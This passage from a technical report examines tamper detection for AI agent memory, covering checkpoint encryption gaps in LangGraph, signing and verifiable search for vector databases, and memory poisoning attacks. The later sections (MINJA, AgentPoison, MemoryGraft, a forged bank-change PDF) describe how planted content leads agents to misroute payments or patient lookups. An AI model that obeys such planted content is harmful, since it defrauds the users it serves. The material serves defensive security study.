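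A hardware key store can apply rules as well as guard the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design in which the agent and the key store register before any session starts, and each session has its own expiry time and quota. The system also fixes the user's exact request before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent cannot change it afterwards. For the accounts assistant, this could keep a web page from altering the user's request, though it couldn't verify that the number in the request was right.

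A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a small program out of reach of the rest of the server. The company could put the signing code there and program it never to sign two different records for the same position. A compromised application could still add a false record 5, but could no longer replace record 1. This works only if the enclave keeps track of the last position it signed. ElephantAgent treats an old copy of memory as an attack even when its seal is genuine, because the seal doesn't show that the copy is current.

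### Recording edits, summaries and branches

Applications legitimately change conversations, but a chained log should only grow. They can fit together if the application records each change as a new, tagged event that points to what it replaces. If the user lowers the limit from 500 to 300, record 3 stays as it was and the application adds:

`{"event": "replace", "position": 5, "target": 3, "target_tag": "t3", "content": "You can pay Halden up to 300 without asking."}`

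When the application builds the model's input, it uses the text from record 5 in place of record 3. An auditor can see both versions. Deleting the event to restore the 500 limit breaks the chain or changes its length.

A summary works the same way. Its event would contain the new text, the range of records it covers and the tag of the last one:

`{"event": "summary", "position": 6, "covers": [1, 5], "last_tag": "t5", "content": "Halden: account 4471, limit 300."}`

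The event identifies the records an auditor would need in order to check the summary's accuracy. If the application later moves records 1 to 5 to an archive, it can start checking from record 6 as long as the stored head still covers that record.

*VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable conversation transcripts, supports branches by treating each user request and the model's response as one node that contains the hash of its parent. Two nodes can share a parent when the user edits a prompt or regenerates an answer. The system commits a final hash for every branch. For the Halden thread, the head should also record which branch is active. Otherwise someone could switch the assistant to an abandoned branch whose tags are all valid.

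VCT treats deletion as a change to the account's state, but erasing personal data from an append-only log creates other problems.

Some information in a log must stay editable. Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers mentions a protocol by Saidi that attaches trust labels to stored content without including them in the content's hash. A company can then lower its trust in a record without making the record look altered. Changes to the labels need tags too, or an attacker could mark a forged invoice as trusted.

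LangGraph already has part of this structure. LangChain documents one `source` label for manual edits and another for copies of other checkpoints. These labels could serve as evidence if an authentication tag covered them.

### What LangGraph's encryption protects

LangGraph's closest thing to a built-in tamper check is its optional encrypted serialiser. LangChain's *from_pycryptodome_aes* states only that the serialiser uses AES, a standard encryption method. AES detects changes only in some modes. In releases from 2025, LangGraph's source code selects a mode called EAX unless the developer chooses another. EAX provides authenticated encryption, as PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* explains. Decryption therefore fails if someone changes a byte of the encrypted Halden checkpoint.

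EAX can also authenticate extra data that stays unencrypted, such as a thread id, but LangGraph doesn't use this option. The method documented in LangChain's *encrypt* accepts only the bytes to encrypt, not the thread or position. Someone could therefore copy an encrypted checkpoint from the other supplier's thread into the Halden thread, and it would decrypt without an error. The encrypted bytes do include the checkpoint's own id, so a loader could at least compare that with the id in the row, but the loading routine in LangChain's guide doesn't.

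The encryption in the 2025 code can also be bypassed. The code adds a suffix to the `type` column of encrypted rows and loads any row without the suffix as unencrypted data, so a company can switch on encryption without losing its old threads. But someone with write access can then replace the encrypted checkpoint with an unencrypted one that contains 9920. OpenZeppelin's *repository encryption*, from a program that relays blockchain transactions, makes a similar compromise. Its newest format binds encrypted data to extra context, but the decoder still accepts plain text and an older format without that context.

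Later LangGraph releases may behave differently. A developer can check on a copy of the database by changing one byte of an encrypted checkpoint and, separately, replacing an encrypted checkpoint with a plain one. Loading should fail in both tests.

Agent Server, LangChain's software for hosting agents, offers built-in AES encryption, which LangChain recommends for most deployments, and custom encryption. LangChain's *Add encryption at rest* gives an example of custom encryption that uses AWS KMS and binds each encrypted checkpoint to a customer's id, but not to its thread or position. The example's decryption code also doesn't compare the id inside the encrypted data with the id of the customer making the request. It would therefore apparently accept one customer's checkpoint in another customer's thread if both customers used the same KMS key. Both versions leave thread ids, checkpoint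 ids and parent ids unencrypted so the server can search for them.

A company that wants the full protection in LangGraph has to write its own checkpointer or wrap an existing one. Each checkpoint's tag should cover the thread id, namespace, checkpoint id, parent's tag, `type`, metadata and stored bytes. The checkpointer should load the checkpoint named in the separately stored head, instead of the row with the highest id.

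The table that stores each step's output needs the same protection. If someone deleted the saved output of a step that had just paid Halden, LangGraph could run that step again and pay twice. So the application needs to detect changes to the number of rows as well as to their contents. LangChain's conformance tests can show whether such a wrapper still works as a checkpointer, but not whether it detects tampering.

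### Other software available today

A checkpoint package for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, can sign checkpoints with HMAC-SHA256, a MAC based on SHA-256, and check them when loading them. The tag covers the run's id, the step number, a version counter, the time and the agent's state, which includes the messages. Changing 4471 to 9920 in the saved state would therefore cause an error when the checkpoint is loaded.

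However, the documented list of signed fields leaves out the history of human approvals, pending writes (changes that the package applies to the state when a run resumes), and the flag that shows whether the package has already applied those writes. According to this list, someone could leave the signed state alone and add a pending write that changes the account number to 9920. Because no tag covers the previous tag and nothing outside the store records the latest version, someone could also delete the newest checkpoint and leave an older, valid one for the package to load.

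Ledger databases record hashes of every change. Microsoft added this feature to Azure SQL Database and SQL Server 2022. The database hashes changed rows into Merkle trees, chains the results, and produces a digest that the operator can keep in separate write-once storage. Checking the database against that digest later will reveal whether someone altered the data files directly or restored an old copy.

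If someone logs in with the application's password and runs an ordinary command to change 4471 to 9920, a ledger database treats the change as a valid transaction. It records the old number, the new one, the login and the time, and verification passes. This record helps an investigator, but the assistant still pays 9920. An append-only table would block the change, but it would accept a new LangGraph checkpoint with a higher id. A ledger database therefore complements the application's own tags but can't replace them.

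Codenotary's immudb lets the client check a Merkle proof each time it reads a value. The client compares the proof with a state it saved earlier, so it can detect a rollback when it reads the value. Here too, someone with valid credentials can write a false value.

Customers also depend on the vendor continuing the service. Amazon closed its ledger database, QLDB, on 31 July 2025. A company should be able to export its records, digests and proofs, and check them without the original database.

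Public transparency logs can hold evidence outside the company's control, but most accept only particular kinds of data. Certificate Transparency logs accept website certificates. Rekor, the log run by the Sigstore project, is meant for software signatures. Sigsum accepts signed hashes and uses witnesses, which is closer to what the accounts company needs. A company can also run its own log, but that log still needs outside witnesses. Google, which developed the log software Trillian, now recommends the newer Tessera for new projects.

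Publishing a plain hash of a message can reveal the message. Anyone who guessed the wording of record 1 would be missing only four digits, and could hash all 10,000 possibilities to find the one that matched. The company should add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and publish only the root for all its threads, perhaps once a day.

This table compares the mechanisms, assuming an attacker who can write to the conversation database but has neither the key nor access to the separately stored head. For checkpoint systems, "within a checkpoint" means that the check detects missing or reordered messages inside one snapshot, but not deletion of the whole snapshot.

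| Mechanism | Edited record | Inserted record | Deleted or reordered record | Record moved from another thread | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain without a key | No | No | No | No | No |
| MAC on each record | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| MAC with thread id and position | Yes | Yes | Except at the end | Yes | No |
| Chained MACs | Yes | Yes | Except at the end | Yes | Single records only |
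| Chained MACs with a separate head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph's EAX encryption | If it refuses plain rows | If it refuses plain rows | Within a checkpoint, if it refuses plain rows | No | No |
| Go package's signed checkpoints | Except pending writes | Except pending writes | Within a checkpoint | Yes | No |

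## What does a vector database check at recall, and can a search result be verified?

Chained tags protect a conversation that the application replays in full. Recall by meaning adds extraction, embedding and search. A fault in embedding or search can give the assistant the wrong memories even if nobody has changed their text.

### From a message to a stored memory

Mem0 is a memory layer that sits between an application and its model. When the application sends new messages, Mem0 looks up related memories, has a language model extract lasting facts, drops duplicates and embeds what remains. By default it keeps these facts, not the original messages. In an example from Mem0's documentation, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats".

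Record 3 of the Halden thread might become this memory:

`{"id": "07e0", "vector": [0.8, 0.6], "text": "May pay Halden up to 500 without asking", "metadata": {"user_id": "user-17"}}`

A real vector would have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

As with a summary, a valid tag on this memory would show that the application saved it, not that the model extracted it correctly. Mem0 has a setting that stores messages exactly as the application sent them. That setting is better for permissions and account numbers because the application can compare the stored text with the tagged log.

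The extraction model reads the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, and Mem0 now stores facts from both "with equal weight". A forged higher limit in record 4 could therefore enter long-term memory and stay there after the company repaired the thread.

Earlier versions of Mem0 let a model update or delete old memories when new information arrived. The current version only adds them, according to Mem0's migration guide. If Halden changes banks, both account numbers stay in the store, and the search has to rank the new one first.

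An application can still update or delete a memory explicitly. *Mem0*, a May 2026 review of the open-source code, found that an update overwrites the record in the vector database and adds an entry to a separate history in SQLite. An operator could compare the two to look for direct edits. But a mismatch would not prove tampering in installations older than version 2.2.1, because Mem0's release notes show that their history could list memories the vector database had rejected.

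Vector databases usually write records with an upsert, which adds a record if the id is new and replaces the existing one if it isn't. Someone who knows the id 07e0 can therefore overwrite the genuine memory in one step, and the database usually keeps no earlier version.

### The score measures only similarity

Suppose the user asks the assistant to deal with the Halden invoice, and the embedding model turns this request into the vector (1, 0). All vectors in this example have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is found by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the products.

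| Memory | Vector | Score for the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine: "May pay Halden up to 500 without asking" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Planted: "May pay Halden up to 5,000 without asking" | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96 |
| Genuine text with an altered vector | (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |

If the application asks for one memory, the assistant reads the planted record, which gives the limit as 5,000. The database has ranked the records correctly, because the planted vector is the closest to the query. The formula does not take into account who wrote a record or when.

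An attacker who can write vectors directly can pair any text with any vector, so they don't need to find wording that embeds well. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "black-hole" attack, which aims to make planted vectors appear in the results of many queries the attacker cannot predict.

The attack in the last row of the table is harder to notice. The attacker leaves the genuine text alone and moves its vector to (0, 1). The score drops from 0.8 to 0, so almost any other memory now ranks higher. The memory is in effect deleted, but anyone who reads through the stored texts will still find it.

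Mem0 also compares keywords, but only to raise the rank of memories that the vector search has already found, so the word "Halden" can't bring back one that it missed. By default, Mem0 also leaves out results that score below 0.1. Changing a memory's metadata can hide it too. If someone edits its `user_id`, a search that filters by user will skip it.

Comparing a query with every vector is slow, so large databases usually search approximately, which can also cause them to miss a memory. A common index called HNSW links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The search starts from a fixed entry point, follows links towards the query, and stops when it no longer finds anything closer, so it may miss some of the nearest vectors. Its recall rate is the share of the nearest vectors it finds. For example, a search that returns nine of the ten nearest has a recall rate of 0.9.

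A missing memory is therefore not proof of an attack. Someone could also hide a record by removing only the links that lead to it, without changing any of the records themselves.

### What the databases themselves check

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), a study of hidden data in vector databases, surveys vendors' documentation from May 2026 on the built-in features of seven products. The results for five of them are below.

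| Database | Authentication and roles | Log of who accessed data | Integrity check on stored vectors | Proof of a record's origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qdrant | Yes | Not fully on by default | No | No |
| Weaviate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pinecone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| pgvector | From PostgreSQL | From PostgreSQL | No | No |

None of the five databases verifies a stored vector before returning it or keeps a tamper-evident history of changes, though an operator can build such checks around the database. Wanger says the databases lack them because they were first used for recommendation and public search, where the vectors were not confidential and few people expected attacks. The study also proposes a signing scheme to fill the gap, so an independent survey would be useful.

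PostgreSQL, the database that pgvector extends, can keep a checksum for each page of data on disk to detect damage from a faulty drive. These checksums don't detect a permitted update that moves a vector to (0, 1), because PostgreSQL writes a new checksum after any permitted update.

Access control is the main protection. Orca Security notes that every major vector database supports authentication, but operators have to enable it, and some don't. UpGuard, a security company, reported in December 2025 that Chroma can run without authentication, which lets anyone who reaches it over the internet read and even update the data. It found that exposed Chroma databases were much rarer than exposed databases of older kinds, but growing in number.

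FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites a count by TrendAI Research of 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how many stores a stranger could rewrite, because an exposed server may still require a password. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes searches for open Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus servers, and says that anyone could search documents about uranium mining.

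Authentication also fails when an application exposes its database key. AnythingLLM, a program that connects language models to documents, had this flaw before version 1.10.0. According to PointGuard AI, anyone could obtain its Qdrant key in plain text without logging in. If the key allowed writing, a visitor could have planted memories or changed the vectors of existing ones.

The filters that separate customers can also fail. In 2026, Mem0 fixed an injection flaw in its connection to the Valkey database that could let special characters in a filter bypass this separation. The flaw resembles the one in LangGraph's Redis checkpointer.

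An outsider who gets in by any of these routes may not have the application's signing key, as in Snyk's demonstration, so a cryptographic check would help.

### Four things to prove

A search result can be wrong in four ways, and a check that catches one of them may miss the rest.

| What the application needs to know | How it could fail for Halden |
|---|---|
| Each record is genuine | Someone adds the memory with a limit of 5,000 |
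| The text and vector belong together | The genuine text now has the vector (0, 1) |
| The result contains the true top *k* | The database leaves out a memory that should rank first |
| The collection is current | The database answers from last month's copy, made before the user withdrew the permission |

### Signing the text and the vector together

One tag can establish both that a record is genuine and that its text and vector belong together, if it covers everything that affects recall:

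*t* = MAC(*k*, collection id, record id, model name, text, vector, metadata)

The model name matters because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable. If the company changes its embedding model, it has to create new vectors and tags for every memory.

Wanger's proposal, VectorPin, uses a digital signature instead of a MAC. The program that creates the vector hashes the text and the vector separately with SHA-256. It then signs both hashes along with the model's name, the vector's length and the time. If a check fails, the checker can tell whether the cause is a changed text, a changed vector, an unexpected model or an unknown key.

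By default, the signature doesn't cover the record's id or its collection, so it would stay valid if someone copied the other supplier's limit of 20,000 into the Halden memories. VectorPin reserves optional fields for the collection, record and customer, and an application that handles permissions should use them.

VectorPin lets an application check only the signature at recall and compare the stored vector in a later audit. That would be a poor choice for the accounts assistant, since the signature remains valid after someone moves the vector. Even a full check at recall covers only the records that the database returns, so it would miss a vector that someone moved to (0, 1) to keep the database from returning it.

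Wanger also describes a nightly or hourly audit of every stored vector, which would find the altered one. The assistant could still act on incomplete memories until the next audit. Like any check on single records, it would also miss a deletion.

Embedding the text again and comparing the result with the stored vector is not a reliable substitute for a signature, because the new vector may not have the same bytes even if the text is unchanged. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An embedding model performs a huge number of additions, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many texts the model processes at once. A provider may also change the model without changing its name.

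An application could instead accept any stored vector whose cosine similarity to a new embedding of the same text is above a threshold such as 0.999. This would catch the move to (0, 1) but not a small shift that swaps two closely ranked memories, and the application would have to embed every text again. A signature made when the vector is stored avoids the re-embedding, because the application only has to hash the stored bytes.

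A hash check works only if the database returns a vector's bytes unchanged. Some databases rescale vectors to length 1 for cosine search, and some forms of compression permanently discard detail. A developer should save a few vectors, read them back and compare the bytes before relying on a hash.

Statistical detectors are not a good substitute. Wanger trained two on clean vectors and tested them on vectors with hidden data. For small rotations of the vectors, their scores ranged from 0.496 to 0.508 across four locally run embedding models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rotations were designed to leave search results unchanged, so the test does not directly measure detection of attacks on recall, but those attacks look no easier to detect. If someone swapped the vectors of two genuine memories, the collection would contain the same vectors as before, and a detector that examines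 only the vectors would find nothing unusual.

### Why valid signatures don't show that nothing is missing

Suppose the user tells the assistant in October, "Ask me before every payment to Halden." Mem0 adds this as a new memory and keeps the old permission. When the invoice arrives, the database returns the permission but not the newer instruction. Both memories have valid signatures, so checking the signature on the permission would not reveal that the instruction is missing.

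An application can make search results partly verifiable by committing to its whole collection of memories. It computes one hash over all of them, such as the root of a Merkle tree, and keeps the hash and the number of records outside the database. Each result can then come with a short proof that it belongs to the current version of the collection. A database that answered from last month's copy would fail this check.

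The proof still does not show that the returned memories are the nearest ones. The permission is in the current collection, but the proof does not cover how close the omitted instruction is to the query.

Researchers can verify an exact search in a few dimensions by dividing the space into regions, committing to the contents of each, and proving that no unsearched region could contain a closer vector. This works poorly in hundreds of dimensions, because a closer vector could lie in almost any region, so the proof has to cover most of the collection. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that such proofs require too many resources to be practical, and that an approximate search does not guarantee the exact answer anyway.

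Recent systems therefore prove only that the database ran an agreed search correctly on an agreed index. If a correct run of that search misses the October instruction, the proof is still valid, but the assistant doesn't receive the instruction.

### Replaying the search

In authenticated nearest-neighbour search, the owner of the memories builds the index and signs a commitment to it before giving the index to the database company. With each result, the company sends evidence that lets the client repeat the search.

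The simplest version puts every vector and its list of neighbours into a Merkle tree. The company sends all the vectors that the search visited, with their proofs, and the client follows the same links. If the company left out a vector on the path, the client would reach a link to a missing vector. Zhou and colleagues measured this method on 999,000 text embeddings of 3,072 numbers each. The evidence for one query came to 77.6 megabytes, 93% of it raw vectors.

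Their own system, VIDA, avoids sending the vectors. The client needs only the distance from the query *q* to each visited vector *x*, and

|*x* − *q*|² = |*x*|² + |*q*|² − 2(*x*·*q*)

The owner has already committed to each vector and its length, so the company only has to supply the product *x*·*q*, with a cryptographic proof that it is correct for the committed vector. The squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the genuine Halden memory at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.08 for the planted one. The client can rank the two memories without receiving either vector.

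A search may visit thousands of vectors, so VIDA combines their products into one equation. For a random number *z*,

(*z x*₁ + *z*² *x*₂ + …)·*q* = *z*(*x*₁·*q*) + *z*²(*x*₂·*q*) + …

If the company had given a false product for any vector, the two sides would almost certainly differ, so one proof covers the whole search. This step alone cut the total time by 92% on average compared with separate proofs. Arranging the Merkle tree to follow the links in the index cut the remaining time by another 46%, because vectors that a search visits together then share more of their proofs.

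On the same 999,000 embeddings, over a 300-megabit-per-second connection, the fastest version of VIDA returned and verified the top 400 results in 0.519 seconds. ANNProof, an earlier system that sends raw vectors, took 6.1 seconds. At the speed of a 4G phone connection, VIDA without its compression feature took 0.63 seconds and ANNProof took 16.7. However, the owner has to prepare the data in advance, which takes about 5.5 times as long for VIDA as for ANNProof.

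VIDA's proofs cover ids, vectors and links, but not the text of a memory. A database could search correctly, return the id 07e0, and attach a text with a limit of 5,000. The application would still need its own tag on the text. It would also need to know which signed index is the latest, or the company could search an old one and return valid evidence for it.

### Proving a search without revealing the collection

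Replaying a search shows the client part of the index. A company that sells access to patents or financial documents may not want that. In a zero-knowledge proof, it shows that it ran a computation correctly while keeping the data private. For a query *q*, a published commitment *c* and a result *R*, the company proves that it knows an index *G* such that

*R* = Search(*G*, *q*) and *c* = Commit(*G*)

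The proof can be small and quick to check, but making it takes far longer than the search. The company has to turn the search into a fixed set of equations, which usually have to cover both sides of a branch, while an ordinary program runs only one. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, rule out comparing a query with every vector because it would need too many equations to be practical.

V3DB groups the vectors into clusters beforehand and searches only those nearest to the query, so every search follows the same fixed steps. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also searches clusters, but scores the full vectors where V3DB uses compressed ones. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts HNSW to use a fixed number of steps and a fixed-size candidate list. The papers use different machines and settings, so their measurements give only a rough idea of the computing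 resources needed.

| Study | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 65,536 | 256 | 24.2 s | 0.01 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 million | 768 | 11.6 s | 0.6 to 1.5 s |
| Avramov and colleagues | 1 million | 128 | 0.8 s | 0.04 s |
| Avramov and colleagues | 100 million | 128 | 2.0 s | 0.07 s |
| Avramov and colleagues | 1 million | 960 | 36.7 s | 1.9 s |

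Atlas's proof time depends much less on the number of vectors than on their length. A hundred times as many vectors made the proof only 2.5 times slower. The proof for the collection with 960 numbers per vector took 46 times as long as for the one with 128, partly because the longer vectors also needed a wider search to reach the same recall rate. Text embeddings usually have several hundred numbers or more, so the last row is a better guide for an agent's memory than the headline 0.8 seconds.

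Progress has been quick. In April 2026, *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported about 50 seconds on a single processor thread for an HNSW search over a million vectors of 128 numbers. With matching settings and similar processors, Atlas took 18.6 seconds on one thread. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) took 96 seconds to make a proof for a 37-gigabyte collection and 3 seconds to check it.

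These systems also change the search to make it easier to prove, so a company could end up with a valid proof of a less accurate search. With V3DB's compressed vectors, the search ranks the true nearest vector first for only about half the queries on a standard test set of a million vectors. Atlas does better, but rounding vectors to 8-bit numbers lowered its score on the same measure by up to 5.2 percentage points. In a test with text embeddings, a proof took 13.3 seconds. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds, but lowered the quality of the answers by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

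A more basic limit is that Atlas proves a result is correct for the index the company committed to, but not that the company built that index properly. If no links in the index led to the October instruction, every search would miss it, and every proof would still pass. VIDA avoids this problem if the owner is honest, because the owner builds the index.

V3DB is meant for disputes, so the company answers queries normally and makes a proof only when a customer challenges a result. That suits a patent search better than a payment, which may already have gone out when the challenge arrives. An assistant that pays invoices could instead wait 12 or even 37 seconds for a proof before sending money, but that delay is too long for a chatbot in the middle of a conversation.

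The accounts company has little reason to use this method for its own memories, because it doesn't need to keep them secret from itself. The method would make more sense if the assistant relied on an outside search service with a private collection.

None of these proofs covers the step that turns the user's request into a vector, which Qiu and colleagues treat as a separate problem. If an embedding service returned (0, 1) instead of (1, 0) for the Halden request, the database could still prove that it had searched correctly, even though it had searched for the wrong vector.

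### Searching inside an enclave

Running the ordinary search program in a secure enclave avoids most of the mathematics. The customer can check from outside which program is running, a feature called remote attestation. *Verifiable, Efficient and Confidentiality-Preserving Graph Search with Transparency* (2025) lists it among the three main security properties of Intel's SGX enclaves. If the agreed program is running and nobody has broken into the enclave, the enclave returns the answers that program gives.

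Searching inside an enclave is much faster than using a zero-knowledge proof. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched 20 million 3-kilobyte vectors from inside an enclave with 90% recall, using one virtual processor and one solid-state drive. Each search took about 12 milliseconds, and the system handled 70 queries a second.

Onyx's main purpose is privacy. The index sits on an ordinary drive outside the enclave, so the company running the server could learn about a query by seeing which parts of the drive the enclave reads. Onyx disguises those reads, which accounts for much of its complexity. It also uses authenticated encryption, so the enclave detects altered data from the drive. An application that needs only integrity could leave out the disguise and might run faster, though Rathee and colleagues designed and tested both protections together.

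The speed depends on strong assumptions. Onyx's security analysis assumes that the processor works as intended, that the program in the enclave has no exploitable bugs, and that a separate mechanism prevents someone from restoring an old copy of the drive. It excludes physical attacks and attacks on remote attestation. Qiu and colleagues object that enclaves move the customer's trust to hardware makers, and that every search has to run in protected hardware even if nobody audits it.

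Two other designs distribute trust differently. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two servers that must not collude. The query stays hidden from both, and the client checks one hash against a published Merkle root. A search over about a million entries takes seconds. Compass, a 2025 system, runs the search on the owner's computer and uses the server only for encrypted storage. Rathee and colleagues put its delay at over a second for 10 million vectors, mostly because of repeated network round trips.

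This table compares the main methods. With all of them, the application has to learn from another source which version of the collection is current, as it does with a stored conversation.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Measured time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on text and vector | The record is unchanged and its parts belong together | Whether the database left something out | None reported, but it needs only hashes and a signature check |
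| Signatures and a commitment to the collection | The returned records also belong to one version of the collection | Whether they are the nearest | None reported |
| Authenticated search | The database ran the agreed search on the owner's index | The text of the record | 0.5 s in VIDA |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same for a private index | Whether the provider built the index properly | 0.8 to 37 s in Atlas |
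| Secure enclave | An approved program ran the search | Flaws in the hardware or program | 0.012 s in Onyx |

### Searching a small store in full

The accounts assistant may not need any of the search proofs. Ten thousand memories are enough for 27 new ones a day for a year. If each vector has 768 numbers of 4 bytes, the vectors take up

10,000 × 768 × 4 = 30,720,000 bytes

or about 31 megabytes. That is less than half the size of the evidence for a single query in the simplest authenticated search. The application can fetch the whole collection, check it, and do the search itself.

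The application updates a hash over all the records, including their ids, texts, vectors and metadata, each time it saves a memory. It keeps the hash, the number of records and a version number in a separate store, as it does with the head of the conversation log. When the application starts, it loads every record, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing the vectors takes about 61 milliseconds, and the texts add a few more. Fetching the data takes about 0.8 seconds over a 300-megabit connection, or much less if the database is in the same data centre.

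The search needs one multiplication for each number in each vector:

10,000 × 768 = 7,680,000

A modern processor core can do this in a few milliseconds. Reading 31 megabytes from memory at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 3 milliseconds, so the transfer probably takes about as long as the arithmetic. Both take much less time than a model call that lasts seconds.

If the database has added the planted memory, moved the genuine vector to (0, 1), dropped the October instruction or restored last month's copy, the hash doesn't match and the application stops. The application's search is exact, so it cannot miss a nearer vector, and it uses no approximate index that someone could tamper with. It doesn't need a separate tag on each memory, although tags would help an investigator find the one that changed.

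This protection lasts only while the application searches its own checked copy. After loading the collection, the application can keep that copy in RAM and compare version numbers before each search. If another program has added a memory, the application has to fetch and check the change before searching.

The method becomes less practical as the collection grows. A million vectors of the same length take up 3.1 gigabytes. Hashing them takes about 6 seconds, and reading them for one search takes about 0.3 seconds. A dedicated server could handle this, but a small web application might not. A service with a million customers also couldn't keep 31 megabytes in RAM for each of them, though it could load a customer's memories when that customer starts a conversation. Because Mem0 no longer merges or replaces memories automatically, its collections will tend to reach these limits sooner.

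Even in a large store, the application can look up payment rules by supplier instead of by similarity. It can keep account numbers and permissions in an ordinary table under the supplier's name and fetch every entry for Halden before a payment. With a count and a hash for each supplier, it can verify that it has the latest version of every entry. It can then use approximate search for memories where an omission does less harm, such as how the user likes invoices summarised.

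## How does false content enter through ordinary writes, and can filters find it?

A count and a hash ensure that the assistant gets back exactly what the application saved about Halden, including anything false. An outsider who wants to redirect Halden's payments may therefore only need to influence what the assistant writes to the store, through a document, a web page, a tool result or a question. Researchers call this memory poisoning, although some also use the term for direct changes to the database.

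Suppose the next invoice comes with a PDF that says Halden has changed banks and now uses account 9920. The user asks the assistant to file the PDF. The assistant reads it, Mem0's model extracts the memory "Halden's account number is now 9920", and the application saves that memory like any other.

When the assistant pays the invoice, the money goes to 9920 even though every integrity check passes. The MAC matches because the application computed it over this text, and the hash and count match because the application updated them. A search proof would show that the memory belongs in the results. Even a model provider's signature would be valid, since the model did write the sentence.

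### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

Early attacks needed access to the store. *AgentPoison* (2024) tested one on three agents, using planted examples and an optimised trigger phrase. The trigger moves a query's embedding into a small region near the planted examples, so the search returns them. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that such an attacker must write to the memory directly and get the trigger into another user's query. A MAC would expose the planted examples if the attacker lacked the key.

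The MINJA attack needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves each question with its reasoning, and later retrieves similar records as examples to follow. The attacker asks routine questions about one patient, adding a claim that this patient's data is now filed under someone else's ID. The agent accepts the claim, reasons from it and saves the result. The attacker then shortens the claim from one question to the next until it is gone, but the agent keeps making the substitution because it is imitating its earlier records. When another user asks about the patient, the agent may retrieve these records and look up the wrong person.

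Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the malicious reasoning. The share of questions that did so ranged from 57.0% for patient ids in the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over someone else's account.

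### Correct memories get in the way

Some of these agents started with an empty memory and the rest with only four records, which is unusual for a system in daily use. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of unrelated harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shop.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger drop on a health-record agent. They stored six correct records before the attack, including two about the targeted patient.

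| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6 to 7% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

This is good evidence that tests on an empty memory exaggerate the danger, but weaker evidence about hospitals, because the experiment used one pair of patients, one question and two small models. The attacker sent only two to four hostile questions, whereas Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 for each target and shortened the claim in several steps. The agent compared questions by counting the letters that differed, not by meaning.

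Memory can be contaminated even when an attack's success rate is low. In the Llama test, the agent accepted almost all the malicious records. They had no effect while it retrieved only three records at a time, but began to influence answers when it retrieved more.

Correct memories may protect the Halden payments less well, because news of a bank change is supposed to override older records. Several old records with 4471 could still outweigh one with 9920.

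### Documents, web pages and tool results

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) put the false content in a document. Their target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o and imitated its records of past successes. The document looked like project notes but contained code. When the agent ran the code, the code built a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%) were malicious, although malicious records made up only 9% of the store.

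These figures measure retrieval and don't show how much harm followed. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but they don't report how often. The attack also requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents, and someone who can get code to run on a server has more direct ways to do damage.

An agent could sign each record after completing a task and ignore unsigned records later. This defence was proposed alongside an attack in which code from a document creates the malicious records, and it should stop that attack. It would not stop MINJA, because there the agent produces the malicious records itself and would sign them.

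*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an attacker's text can reach an agent's long-term memory, assuming the attacker can only place text where the agent will read it. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing rule to save whatever seems useful, which is how the false Halden PDF gets in. It may summarise a long conversation and keep a claim because it appears several times. It may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker suggested.

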